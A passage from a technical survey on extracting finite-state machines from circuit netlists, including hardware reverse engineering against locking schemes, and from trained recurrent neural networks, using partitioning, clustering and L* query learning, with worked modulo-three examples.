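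Still, the search takes far less computation than learning a machine by guessing inputs from outside. One of the protection schemes in these designs, HARPOON, adds states that the circuit must pass through in the right order before it works normally. For a version with 30 state flip-flops and four inputs, its designers estimated the chance of unlocking the circuit with random inputs at 10⁻⁴⁷. Fyrbiak and colleagues point out that a graph search of the same version needs at most 2³⁴ evaluations, which would take about ten days at the SHA-3 speed.

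The AES graph shows why this defeats the protection. It splits into three strongly connected components: the added locking states, a set of trap states that the circuit can't leave, and the original machine. A path from the reset state to the original machine gives the secret input sequence.

### Avoiding full enumeration

Most of these evaluations are redundant, because a state with half a million possible inputs may have only three or four successors. Several techniques exploit this.

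A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph of yes-or-no tests on its variables, with identical parts merged. Fyrbiak and colleagues use these diagrams to evaluate the next-state logic, but still try the inputs one at a time. Wallat and colleagues include a version of this search in their HAL software, but recommend it only for machines of reasonable size because the running time grows quickly with the size of the register and the complexity of its feedback logic.

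Diagrams save more when they represent whole sets of states. McElvain, in *Methods and apparatuses for automatic extraction of finite state machines*, the 2001 patent that introduced the feedback rule, describes a set by a Boolean function that is true for its members. An operation called Smooth then finds the values of one variable for which some value of another makes a function true. Applied to the next-state logic, it can find every state s′ for which there is a state s in the current set and an input x such that

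s′ = next(s, x)

In the modulo-three circuit, one such step takes the set {00} to {01, 10}. A second step from those two states reaches only 00, 01 and 10, which were already found, so the search ends. The number of steps depends on how far the most distant state is from the start, and the computation each step requires depends on how large the diagrams become.

A satisfiability solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. An analyst can use it to find an input that leads out of a given state, exclude the resulting successor, and repeat until no more exist. From 00, the solver might return 01, then 10, then report that there are no others. With 19 input bits, a state with four successors would take five queries instead of 524,288 evaluations, although each query may take much longer than an evaluation.

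A search like this finds at least one input for each arrow, but not necessarily the full condition under which the circuit follows it. According to Brunner, the 2023 tool REFSM-SAT is faster than the earlier REFSM but does not give the transition conditions. A graph without those conditions may be enough to tell whether a dangerous state is reachable, but not to reproduce the controller.

*Netlist Reverse Engineering for High-Level Functionality Reconstruction* (Meade, Zhang and Jin, 2016) introduced REFSM to help buyers of chips and circuit designs find malicious changes when they have no trusted version for comparison. Brunner explains that before searching, REFSM removes flip-flops more than a set distance from the given state flip-flops. If the circuit is still too large, it repeats this with a shorter distance. It then tries every pattern on the remaining inputs, so having fewer inputs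 reduces the work.

Another way to rebuild the state graph is automatic test-pattern generation, which chip manufacturers use to find inputs that would expose a defect. It searches for inputs that produce a required value on a particular wire, and the same kind of search can find an input that takes the register from one state to another. Karadağ and colleagues list it among the methods for rebuilding state graphs, and the 2023 tool FSMx-Ultra uses it.

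### What the result depends on

The search treats each pattern in the register as a state, so the state map just reads the register. The search computes each transition by evaluating the gates, and it follows every transition it finds. The condition for recovery therefore holds by construction for all reachable states and for input strings of any length. No amount of input-output testing could establish this without some limit on the number of states.

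This guarantee applies only to the circuit the analyst gave to the search. The graph can still be wrong for the chip if the analyst chose the wrong flip-flops, started from the wrong state, used a netlist with errors, or misplaced the boundary around the next-state logic.

A small circuit in McElvain's patent shows why the starting state matters. It has two flip-flops, here called m and n, and an enable signal e:

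- next m = e AND n
- next n = m OR (NOT e AND n)

A reset sets mn to 01. The circuit stays there while e is 0, moves to 10 when e is 1, and returns to 01 on the next tick, so it has two states. Starting from 00 would give one state, because both formulas give 0 from there whatever e is. Starting from 11 would give three, since the circuit can stay in 11 or move to 01.

The netlist usually shows the reset state through the flip-flops' initial values or reset signals. If there is no asynchronous reset, which acts without waiting for the clock, McElvain looks for an input that sends every state to the same next state. If none exists, his method does not extract the machine. It would fail on the modulo-three circuit without its reset wire, because each symbol takes the three states to three different successors. An analyst could still start from any of the three states and find the correct arrows,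 but would not know which strings the machine accepts.

Fyrbiak and colleagues needed another way to find a starting state when a protection scheme made the initial pattern different on every chip. They looked in the output logic for control signals that were 1 for only one pattern. That pattern had to be a real state of the original machine, so they searched from it. In the SHA-3 circuit, one such signal was connected to the reset inputs of 1,608 flip-flops, which identified its pattern as the original initial state.

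Errors in the netlist are harder to notice. Karadağ and colleagues report that almost all netlist analysis methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when the netlist is recovered from chip images. Dust can hide parts of the circuit, and software can confuse thin wires that lie close together. Simple checks catch some resulting errors, such as unconnected inputs, but a wrong gate can leave a circuit that looks valid.

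For example, suppose the image software misses the inverter on a in the first term of the formula for next b:

next b = (NOT x AND a AND NOT b) OR (x AND a)

The search again finds 00, 01 and 10, and each state has one successor for each symbol. But two of the six arrows are wrong. On input 0, state 00 now leads back to itself, and state 10 leads to 01 instead of 00. The graph alone doesn't reveal the error, but testing the chip on the string 0 would, because the faulty graph accepts that string and the real machine rejects it.

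### Where to draw the boundary

An analyst also has to decide which gates belong to the machine and which wires count as its inputs. McElvain starts with the minimum extraction region, which contains the state register and every gate on a path from the register's outputs back to its inputs. Wires that enter this region become the machine's inputs.

The search tries these inputs in every combination, including some that may never occur in the chip. In McElvain's two-flip-flop circuit, for example, an inverter produces NOT e, but it lies outside the minimum region because no feedback path passes through it. The search therefore treats e and NOT e as independent inputs to the region, although they always have opposite values. When it sets both to 0, state 01 leads to 00, and when it sets both to 1, state 01 leads to 11, so it finds four states instead of two. McElvain calls these additions phantom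 states and phantom transitions.

The analyst can remove these impossible combinations either by extending the region backwards to include the inverter, which leaves only e as an input, or by adding a rule that the two wires always differ. McElvain gives the example of a 2-to-4 decoder, a circuit that uses two input bits to select one of four output wires. If the region starts after the decoder, its four input wires appear to have 16 combinations, but only four can occur. Including the decoder removes the impossible ones and halves the number of input bits, so the search also takes less computation.

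The region can't keep growing, because too much logic makes the analysis difficult or impossible. McElvain's method traces the incoming wires back a limited distance and chooses the set of signals with the lowest total weight. Signals that the designer named get lower weights, on the assumption that they are probably meaningful inputs. McElvain wrote the patent for a design program, where this works, but a netlist recovered from a chip doesn't include the designer's names.

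Some signal combinations are also impossible because of the circuit's history. For example, two request signals might never arrive together because another controller prevents it. The analyst could prove this only by adding that controller's states to the search. In practice, the graph may therefore contain transitions the chip can never make.

If the state flip-flops, starting state and netlist are correct, the extra input combinations can only add states and arrows to the graph, because the search also tries every input that can occur. Any state that is unreachable in the graph is then unreachable in the chip. If the graph contains a path to a dangerous state, the analyst still has to check whether the rest of the chip can produce the required inputs.

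### One flip-flop too few or too many

The modulo-three circuit also shows what happens when the state register itself is wrong. Suppose an analyst finds flip-flop a but misses b. The signal from b then becomes an input, which can be 0 or 1 at any time, and only the formula for next a remains:

| Present a | Next a on x = 0 | Next a on x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 if b = 0, 1 if b = 1 | 1 if b = 0, 0 if b = 1 |
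| 1 | 0 if b = 0, 1 if b = 1 | 0 |

From a = 0, either symbol can lead to either state. This no longer describes a counter, because the remaining bit can't distinguish R0 from R1. The graph also contains a phantom transition, from a = 1 back to itself on input 0. That transition requires b = 1, but the circuit never reaches a state where both bits are 1.

The search gives no warning because the table is still a valid state machine with two inputs, x and b. The analyst can look for the mistake by tracing b to its source. This is a flip-flop whose next value depends on a, so b is not independent of the machine. But real controllers also receive signals from data flip-flops that they influence, so this dependence suggests but does not prove that treating b as an input was a mistake.

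Now suppose the analyst finds both state flip-flops but mistakenly adds a third, t, which changes value at every clock tick and is not connected to the others. The search starts from 000 and finds six states, because each remainder modulo three can occur with t at 0 or 1. These states form the modulo-six counter from earlier. Each symbol changes the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s by one, so t records whether that difference is even or odd. This parity and the remainder modulo three together determine the remainder modulo six.

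Minimisation can remove the extra states if the outputs do not depend on t. It first separates the accepting states from the rejecting ones, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. Here the accepting group contains the two versions of R0. The rejecting group splits because a 1 takes both versions of R1 to the accepting group, but takes both versions of R2 to a rejecting state. No further split is possible, so three groups remain. If t controlled an output, such as a lamp, describing the circuit's behaviour would require all six states.

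Extra flip-flops are therefore easier to correct than missing ones. Each extra one can double the number of states, which increases computing time, but the larger graph still contains the information needed to recover the smaller one. Without b, the analyst would have to go back to the netlist.

### Counters inside controllers

Minimisation can't remove a counter that affects what the controller does. Suppose a controller waits for a start signal, then sets a two-bit counter to 3 and turns on a running bit, r. The counter falls by one at each tick, and the controller returns to waiting on the tick after the counter reaches 0. The search finds five states, one waiting and four running, with the counter at 3, 2, 1 and 0. No two are future-equivalent, because each is a different number of ticks away from waiting.

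To separate out counters, Fyrbiak and colleagues look for runs of states that each have only one successor, whatever the inputs. A run can start just after a state with more than one successor, or at a state with several predecessors, and it continues until the machine reaches a state with more than one successor. The four running states in this example form such a run. The bit r stays at 1 throughout while both counter bits change, so the algorithm keeps r and removes the counter.

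The remaining controller has two states. It starts running on the start signal and stops when the counter reaches 0. Removing the counter is the same operation as missing a flip-flop, since the register no longer determines by itself when the running state ends. But here the analyst knows what was removed and can label the arrow "counter has reached 0".

The rule fails when real control states follow a fixed sequence. In the protected AES and SHA-3 designs, it classified every state flip-flop as part of a counter, because the circuit moved through the added trap states regardless of its inputs. Fyrbiak and colleagues used this result as a sign of trap states. But an unprotected controller that always goes through the same few steps after a reset could cause the same error.

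### State without a flip-flop

These methods all assume that a circuit keeps its state in flip-flops. Timing Camouflage, a protection technique that Brunner applies to state machines, breaks this assumption by removing a flip-flop and adjusting the circuit's timing so that the circuit behaves as before.

Normally, a signal leaves one flip-flop and reaches the next within one clock tick. If a designer removes a flip-flop from the middle of a longer path, the signal arrives one tick too early. Slowing the path by the right amount restores the original timing, and the signal still travelling through the gates then stores the missing bit. The netlist lists gates and connections but not delays, so an analyst would assume that the signal arrives within a single tick.

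Ignoring delay can make the recovered machine badly wrong. As an illustration, not taken from Brunner's tests, suppose the designer of the one-hot modulo-three circuit replaces the flip-flop for R1 with delay. An analyst who ignores the delay treats R1's logic as ordinary gates that feed straight into the other two flip-flops. The formulas then lead from R0 to R2 and from R2 back to R0 on either symbol. The recovered machine alternates between two states whatever its input, while the chip still counts modulo three.

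Timing Camouflage works only on flip-flops without combinational feedback, but many state flip-flops have it. Brunner therefore developed two ways to redesign a state machine so that at least one flip-flop has no combinational feedback. She reports that the combined method prevented existing techniques from extracting the correct machine. Finding the missing state would require delay estimates as well as a correct netlist.

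### Exact graphs that no one can read

Even an exact graph may be of little use to a person. One of the UART candidates in Fyrbiak and colleagues' tests mixed the transmitter's two state flip-flops with 14 others. Searching all 16 flip-flops with six input bits would take at most 2²² evaluations, the same limit as the AES search that took five minutes. The resulting graph could have up to 65,536 states, compared with at most four for the transmitter's own register.

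The labels on the arrows can also be unwieldy. Brunner points out that state tables usually list transition conditions as input values, so a single arrow may need many rows. In the SHA-3 controller, each state has 524,288 input combinations. An analyst would want to replace thousands of rows with a short condition such as "start is 1 and reset is 0".

Brunner developed four ways to correct a proposed set of state flip-flops, to get closer to the human-readable machine she aims for. The simplest first removes any flip-flop that has no path back to itself. For each remaining flip-flop, it then counts how many others it has no path to or from, and removes the one with the highest count. It repeats the count and removal until every remaining pair has a path in at least one direction.

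In the example of the modulo-three register with the unrelated bit t, a and b are connected to each other, but no path links t to either of them. The method removes t and keeps a and b, so the search produces the correct three states from the start.

A stricter version requires paths in both directions, which would also remove a counter that sends signals to the controller but receives none from it. Two other versions require feedback paths to pass only through gates and state flip-flops, and can add a missing flip-flop if it lies on such a path. Brunner found that these corrections mostly improved the results of methods that compare the logic in front of each flip-flop, but they do not guarantee it. They would not remove the countdown counter in the earlier example, because the controller starts the counter and the counter sends back a stop signal.

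The graph can also be simplified after the search. Meade, Zhang and Jin included a heuristic for splitting a recovered machine into independent ones. It would split the four-state parity machine, for example, into two graphs with two states each, which show more clearly what the circuit does.

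## How can a recurrent network's continuous states be grouped into automaton states?

The search that rebuilds a circuit's state graph always ends, because a register can hold only finitely many patterns. A recurrent network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so a search that treated every new vector as a new state might never finish. To get an automaton from the network, an analyst first has to decide which vectors count as the same state.

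In 1989, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in strings generated by a finite automaton, and concluded that clusters of hidden vectors could represent the automaton's states. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) then extracted complete DFAs in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Most later methods share a recipe:

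1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden states.
2. Partition the space of hidden states into regions, and treat each region as an automaton state.
3. Record which region the network moves to from each region on each symbol, and whether it accepts there.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

The methods differ mainly in how they draw the regions.

### Dividing the space into a grid

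Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose units take values between 0 and 1. The next value of unit i is

Sᵢ(t+1) = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t))

where the sum runs over all j and k, Sⱼ(t) is the present value of unit j, and Iₖ(t) is 1 if the current symbol is the k-th in the alphabet and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights W, and g squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Each symbol therefore selects its own matrix of weights, much as it selects a column in a transition table. One unit also serves as the output, and the network accepts when that unit is above 0.5.

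The method cuts the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this divides the space into qᴺ boxes. A breadth-first search then explores them:

1. Make the box that contains the initial hidden state the first automaton state.
2. Feed the network each symbol from that hidden state, and find the box in which each new vector lands.
3. If the box is new, add a state for it and keep the vector. If the search has already visited the box, add only the arrow and discard the vector.
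4. Repeat from each kept vector until no new boxes appear.

In Omlin and Giles's worked example, a network with two units has learned to reject strings that contain three consecutive 0s. With q = 3 there are nine boxes, and the search reaches six of them. Minimisation then gives the correct four-state DFA.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Even with q = 2, a network of eight units has 2⁸ = 256 boxes, and one of 50 units has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The search visits only the boxes that the network's states reach, which made it practical for Omlin and Giles's eight-unit networks. But Weiss and colleagues, whose own method uses counterexamples to refine its partition, found the grid impractical for networks of 50 units or more.

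### One vector stands for each box

With q = 2, each unit is classed as low or high, so each box is a bit pattern and the procedure resembles the search over flip-flop values. In a circuit, the pattern and the input determine the next pattern, but in a recurrent network, two vectors in the same box can lead to different boxes on the same input. The search follows only the first vector it reaches in each box.

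Suppose a two-unit network counts modulo three perfectly and its hidden state is always one of three vectors, with values invented for illustration.

| Remainder | Output unit | Other unit | Box when q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | high, low |
| R1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | low, low |
| R2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | low, low |

The search starts from the vector for R0, which is in the low-low box. Input 0 leads to the vector for R1, which the search keeps because it is in a new box. Input 1 leads to the vector for R2, which the search discards because it is in the same box as R0. From the vector for R1, a 0 leads back into the low-low box and a 1 leads back to the vector for R0. The extracted machine has two states and rejects the string 10, although the network accepts it.

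If the search had tried 1 before 0, it would have kept the vector for R2 instead. That would swap the arrows out of the low-low box, and the machine would accept 10 but reject 01. With q = 3, a boundary at one third separates 0.2 from 0.4, and the search finds the correct three states.

The grid search tests one vector per region, so it can't detect when other vectors in the region break the condition for recovery. Missing a flip-flop has a similar effect, but it shows up as an extra input, whereas the grid search returns an ordinary deterministic table that gives no sign of the error.

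### Choosing the number of intervals

Omlin and Giles tested how the choice of q affects the result. They labelled strings with a randomly generated ten-state DFA, made five training sets of different sizes, and trained 25 networks on each. From every network they extracted DFAs with q from 2 to 10, and kept those that classified the whole training set correctly. The smallest of these consistent DFAs always came from the lowest value of q. They then measured errors on 1,000 random strings, each 1,000 symbols long:

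| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent DFA | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

They therefore recommend raising q from 2 and stopping at the first DFA that fits the training strings. Larger DFAs, they suspect, overfit.

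The extracted DFA is more accurate than the network it came from, which makes it useful for learning the original language but less good as a description of the network. With 1,000 training strings, the network misclassifies about 4.6% of the long strings and the DFA almost none, so the two must disagree on roughly that share. Omlin and Giles attribute the network's errors to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer, and the DFA does not reproduce this instability.

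### Clustering the vectors

Unlike a fixed grid, the k-means algorithm bases its regions on where the recorded vectors lie. It places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This produces k regions, however many units the network has.

Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means as a baseline for their own method, following *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). They recorded the hidden state after every prefix of every sample string and sorted the vectors into 20 clusters. A majority of the vectors in each cluster determined whether it was an accepting state and where each symbol led. After minimisation, this gave the correct DFA for the first six Tomita grammars, including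 three states for the modulo-three language. On the seventh, it produced a single-state DFA with 57% accuracy, close to chance.

Voting on each transition uses more evidence than taking one vector per region, but it can hide a bad partition. The extracted DFA does not record the size of the majority, which would show how closely the vectors in a cluster agree. A transition chosen by 51 votes to 49 therefore looks the same as one chosen by 100 to 0.

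Both the grid and k-means require the analyst to choose the number of regions before knowing how many states there are. A partition that is too coarse merges states that behave differently, as in the two-unit example, while one that is too fine can memorise the sample. In the extreme case, every recorded vector has its own region, and the automaton is just a list of the sample strings with their answers. It classifies those strings correctly but has no transitions for most others. Analysts usually try several values and pick the best automaton by some rule, such as Omlin and Giles's preference for the smallest consistent one. John Kolen raised a more basic objection in the 1990s, that the extracted states may be illusory whatever the partition.

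### Splitting regions that behave ambiguously

Distance is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because the network can behave differently from two nearby state vectors. CrySSMEx, an algorithm Jacobsson published in 2006, divides the state space according to what the network does next. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, describes a version that extracts Moore machines.

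The algorithm begins with a single region that contains every recorded vector. If vectors in a region give different outputs, it splits the region by output. If the outputs agree but some symbol leads to several regions, it picks the symbol whose destination is most uncertain and splits the region by where that symbol takes each vector. It then merges any regions that are indistinguishable in the recorded data, and repeats until every transition is deterministic.

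On a network that counts modulo three, CrySSMEx first separates R0 from R1 and R2, then R1 from R2. Minimisation makes the same splits in a finished automaton, but CrySSMEx applies them to vectors before the states have been identified.

Merging is less straightforward, because the sample may not include transitions on every symbol from every region. Region A may then be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A and C clearly differ. The original algorithm merged regions cautiously in such cases, while the later version merges all three. Jacobsson and colleagues acknowledge that this will not always work, though it did in their experiments.

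One test of the algorithm used a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. The data came from 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The first split produced a machine with five states, and the next round produced one with seven. Both machines were small enough to read, and they showed that the network almost always predicted "that" after a noun. This prediction is grammatical, and it explains how the network handled sentences in which familiar nouns appeared in unfamiliar roles.

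CrySSMEx ran for 38 rounds before the machine became deterministic, and by then the machine was very hard to read. The algorithm splits a region even if the ambiguity comes from a transition that occurs only once, so many states were based on little data. An analyst can stop early and accept a readable machine with some uncertain transitions, or continue to a more accurate one. The analyst no longer has to set the number of regions in advance, but the extracted machine may still memorise the sample.

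### Merging states in a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start from the opposite extreme, giving each prefix in a sample of short strings its own state. They run the network on these strings and arrange the prefixes in a tree, where each arrow adds one symbol. Each node stores the network's output and hidden vector for its prefix. The tree is already an automaton, but it covers only the sampled strings and their prefixes.

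The algorithm merges two nodes if they have the same answer and their vectors point in nearly the same direction:

cos(v₁, v₂) > 1 − κ

The cosine is 1 when the directions are identical, and κ sets how much difference the analyst tolerates. The merged node keeps the arrows of both original nodes. Merging can create loops, which let the automaton handle strings longer than any in the sample.

For the modulo-three language, a tree of all strings up to length two is enough, provided that the vectors for each remainder are similar. It has seven nodes:

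| Remainder | Prefixes that merge | Arrows in the merged node |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | the empty string, 01, 10 | 0 to R1, 1 to R2 |
| R1 | 0, 11 | 0 to R2, 1 to R0 |
| R2 | 1, 00 | 0 to R0, 1 to R1 |

The three merged nodes contain all six transitions of the original table.

The choice of the tolerance κ still matters. On the second Tomita grammar, which requires the same pair of symbols to repeat, a κ of 0.5 merged too many states and left a machine that accepted only the empty string. With a κ of 0.01, the machine was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. A small κ is therefore safer, just as including an extra flip-flop when recovering a state machine from a circuit does less harm than missing one.

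There is also a theoretical reason for choosing 0.01. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its hidden values move towards −1 and 1. In the limit, the vector is a bit pattern and the network is a finite automaton. Two 100-entry patterns that differ in one entry have a cosine of 0.98, below the threshold of 0.99, so only identical patterns would merge. Real networks only approach this limit, but Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the result still holds if the vectors, scaled to length one, are close enough to their limiting patterns. For 100 units and κ = 0.01, the distance can be up to about 0.03 under their formula.

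In one experiment, simple 100-unit recurrent networks were trained to perfect accuracy on all seven Tomita grammars, and automata were extracted from them using 300 strings. The automata for the first six grammars were correct in all five runs, and the one for the modulo-three language had three states. On the seventh grammar, average accuracy was 99.6%, and three of the five runs gave exactly the right DFA.

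Merrill and Tsilivis also compared two versions of the modulo-three network, one trained for two passes through the data and the other for 20. Both classified the development strings perfectly, but the longer-trained one needed far fewer sample strings to yield the correct automaton. Across the first six grammars, the number of states before minimisation generally fell with further training. They think training gradually pulls together the vectors that represent the same state, possibly because the vectors' values move closer to −1 and 1.

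### Building the partition into the network

All these methods produce an automaton that is separate from the network. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead changed the network so that its memory became discrete. They wanted to understand networks that play video games, which take an image as input and output an action.

They first trained an ordinary recurrent network to play and recorded its hidden vectors. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on those vectors. Each unit in its compressed layer could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Once the reconstructions were good enough, they inserted the autoencoder into the loop that carries the hidden state from one step to the next. A similar autoencoder made the image features discrete. Where adding the autoencoders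 harmed play, they trained the combined network further to match the original network's action probabilities.

The combined network passes all its memory through the discrete layer, so the same pattern always has the same effect, and the network is a finite-state machine by construction. A layer of 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible patterns, but only those that occur during play become states. Koul and colleagues recorded the transitions between these states and minimised the resulting machine. The ranges below cover four sizes of the discrete layers.

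| Game | Original score | Score with discrete memory | States before minimisation | States after | Distinct observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

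The small machines revealed how the players chose their actions, which was hard to see from watching the games. In the three-state Pong machine, the next state depends only on the observation, so the player needs no memory. The Bowling machine does not use the screen. It plays a fixed opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which can work because the researchers used deterministic versions of the games. In Freeway, the player always moves up.

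The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the player must press a button to continue. The original network did this, but the discrete version waited until time ran out. An eight-state machine for the discrete version therefore lacks the original network's ability to continue after the first board.

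Koul and colleagues also tried the Tomita grammars, using networks with ten hidden units. The modulo-three language needs only three states, but the extracted machine had 518, or 11 after minimisation. The network was only 99% accurate, so some of the extra states may reflect its mistakes, but the autoencoder could have introduced others. On the parity language, the size of the discrete layer mattered a lot. With 16 units, minimisation reduced 316 states to the correct four, but with eight units it left 115, and accuracy fell to 96%. A partition that groups together states the machine needs to distinguish can therefore make the machine larger as well as less accurate.

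### Extraction from real language data

Clustering is still used, now combined with splitting. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) uses both to build finite-state transducers, which are state machines that turn one string into another. A transducer resembles a Mealy machine, but it may output several symbols or none for each input symbol. The goal is to produce small, fast programs for tasks such as inflecting words.

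One method trains a simple recurrent network to predict the output for each input symbol, with a penalty on large weight matrices that encourages hidden states to settle into stable points. It groups the hidden vectors with k-means, then looks for clusters where the same symbol leads to different outputs or different next clusters. If each alternative occurs often enough, the method trains a classifier to split the cluster. If an alternative is rare, the method deletes it. CrySSMEx tends to add states for one-off events. Deleting rare alternatives avoids this, but gives the analyst another threshold to tune.

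For inflection, accuracy on unseen words ranged from 38% for Tagalog to 99% for Nyanja. For Cebuano it was 86.5%, the same as for a hand-written transducer. OSTIA, an older algorithm that merges states in a prefix tree without a neural network, reached 13.5%. Hidden states seem to help show which states to group together, though the comparison also reflects other differences. Ginn and colleagues aligned the input and output letters in advance and added artificial input strings, with outputs supplied by the network. In tests on a few datasets, leaving out these strings lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

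The method did much worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracies between 6% and 60%. One reason is that the network reads from left to right and has to choose a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it sees the next letter. Its hidden states contain no information about that letter yet, so partitioning them differently would not help. A transducer could delay its output until it reads the next letter, but the alignment that Ginn and colleagues used does not allow this.

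Their transducers are also much larger than the handmade ones. The extracted Cebuano machine has 280 states and the handmade one has 30, though both are equally accurate on the test words. Minimisation does not remove the difference, partly because it treats each pair of input and output symbols as a single symbol. Two transducers that produce the same words but output some letters at different steps can therefore have different numbers of states even after minimisation.

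## How do queries and counterexamples extract an automaton?

Partition methods start from the network's hidden vectors, but an automaton can also be extracted from the network's outputs. This approach looks for continuations that show two input histories are not future-equivalent. An algorithm can't try every continuation, but it can search for the few that separate the states.

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, introduced L*, an algorithm that learns a regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

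Queries make the problem much easier. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. With membership and equivalence queries, L* always finds the smallest DFA for a regular language, and it takes a polynomial number of steps according to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

### L* on the modulo-three machine

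L* keeps a table with a prefix for each row and a suffix for each column. Each entry records whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they can't be future-equivalent, because any suffix where the rows differ separates the prefixes. If their rows are the same, L* treats them as one state until a counterexample shows otherwise.

The table begins with the empty string, written ε, as its only prefix and suffix. L* then adds the prefixes 0 and 1, to see where each symbol leads. The language contains ε but neither 0 nor 1, so 0 has a new row and becomes a second state. L* extends it to 00 and 01, and finds no further new rows:

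| Prefix | Suffix ε | What the row shows |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | state A, where the machine starts |
| 0 | reject | state B, which A reaches on 0 |
| 1 | reject | A leads to B on 1 |
| 00 | reject | B leads to B on 0 |
| 01 | accept | B leads to A on 1 |

Every transition in the table now leads to a state already in it, so the table is closed and L* proposes this two-state DFA. The grid search extracted the same wrong machine from the two-unit network when R1 and R2 fell into one box.

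The string 11 is a counterexample. The DFA moves from A to B and back to A, so it accepts, but two 1s leave remainder 1 and the language rejects the string. (The string 10 would also serve, since the DFA rejects it and the language accepts it.)

L* now has to locate the DFA's error. _L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata_ (2016) explains Rivest and Schapire's version, which replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefix that stands for the state the DFA has reached. The original counterexample, 11, is not in the language. After the first 1, the DFA is in B, whose prefix is 0, so the replacement gives 01, which is in the language. Because the answer changed, the DFA was wrong to send 1 and 0 to the same state. The rest of the counterexample, the suffix 1, separates them.

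L* adds this suffix as a column. The prefix 1 now has a row of its own and becomes a third state, so L* extends it to 10 and 11:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | R0 |
| 0 | reject | accept | R1 |
| 1 | reject | reject | R2 |
| 00 | reject | reject | R2 |
| 01 | accept | reject | R0 |
| 10 | accept | reject | R0 |
| 11 | reject | accept | R1 |

The table is closed again and contains all six transitions of the modulo-three machine. For example, the row for 00 shows that R1 leads to R2 on a 0. The teacher accepts this DFA after two equivalence queries and membership queries on 11 different strings.

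Each counterexample adds at least one state, and the number of states can't exceed the number of future-equivalence classes, so the process must end. For a language whose smallest automaton has n states and k symbols, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. Filling the table takes at most about kn² membership queries, and analysing the counterexamples takes a few more.

### Making a trained network the teacher

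Weiss and colleagues used L* with a trained recurrent network as the teacher. A membership query is simple, because the network just classifies the string. An equivalence query is much harder, because it covers infinitely many strings. The teacher could test random strings, but finding a counterexample this way may take a long time when the DFA is nearly right.

Weiss and colleagues instead compare the DFA with a rough automaton built from the network's hidden states. They build it with the same search as Omlin and Giles, but replace the fixed grid with a partition that starts as a single region. The comparison feeds the same symbols to the network and the DFA, and pairs each region with the DFA state that it first meets there. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

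- The network and the DFA classify a string differently. The string is a counterexample, and the teacher returns it to L*.
- The search returns to a region while the DFA is in a different state from the one paired with that region. Suppose that string u led there first and string v leads there now. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, so some suffix w separates the two DFA states, and the DFA gives different answers for uw and vw. The rough automaton gives the same answer for both.

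In the second case, the teacher runs the network on uw and vw. If the DFA is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network treats u and v differently, so their vectors should not share a region. The method then splits the region with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as much space as possible between its boundary and the nearest examples. Each split adds only one region, however many units the network has. The comparison then starts again.

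The two-unit network from the grid example shows how this works and how it can fail. Its hidden state is (0.9, 0.2) for R0, (0.1, 0.2) for R1 and (0.1, 0.4) for R2, where the first number is the output unit's value. Suppose L* has proposed the two-state DFA. The comparison first pairs the single region with A. After a 0 is read, the network is still in that region, but the DFA has moved to B. The empty suffix separates A from B, and the network accepts ε and rejects 0, as the DFA does. The teacher therefore splits the region halfway between 0.9 and 0.1 on the output unit.

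On the second attempt, R0 is in one region and R1 and R2 are in the other. The DFA is in A whenever the network is in the first region and in B whenever the search reaches the second. No conflicts remain, so the teacher accepts the two-state DFA, although the DFA and the rough automaton both disagree with the network on 10 and 11.

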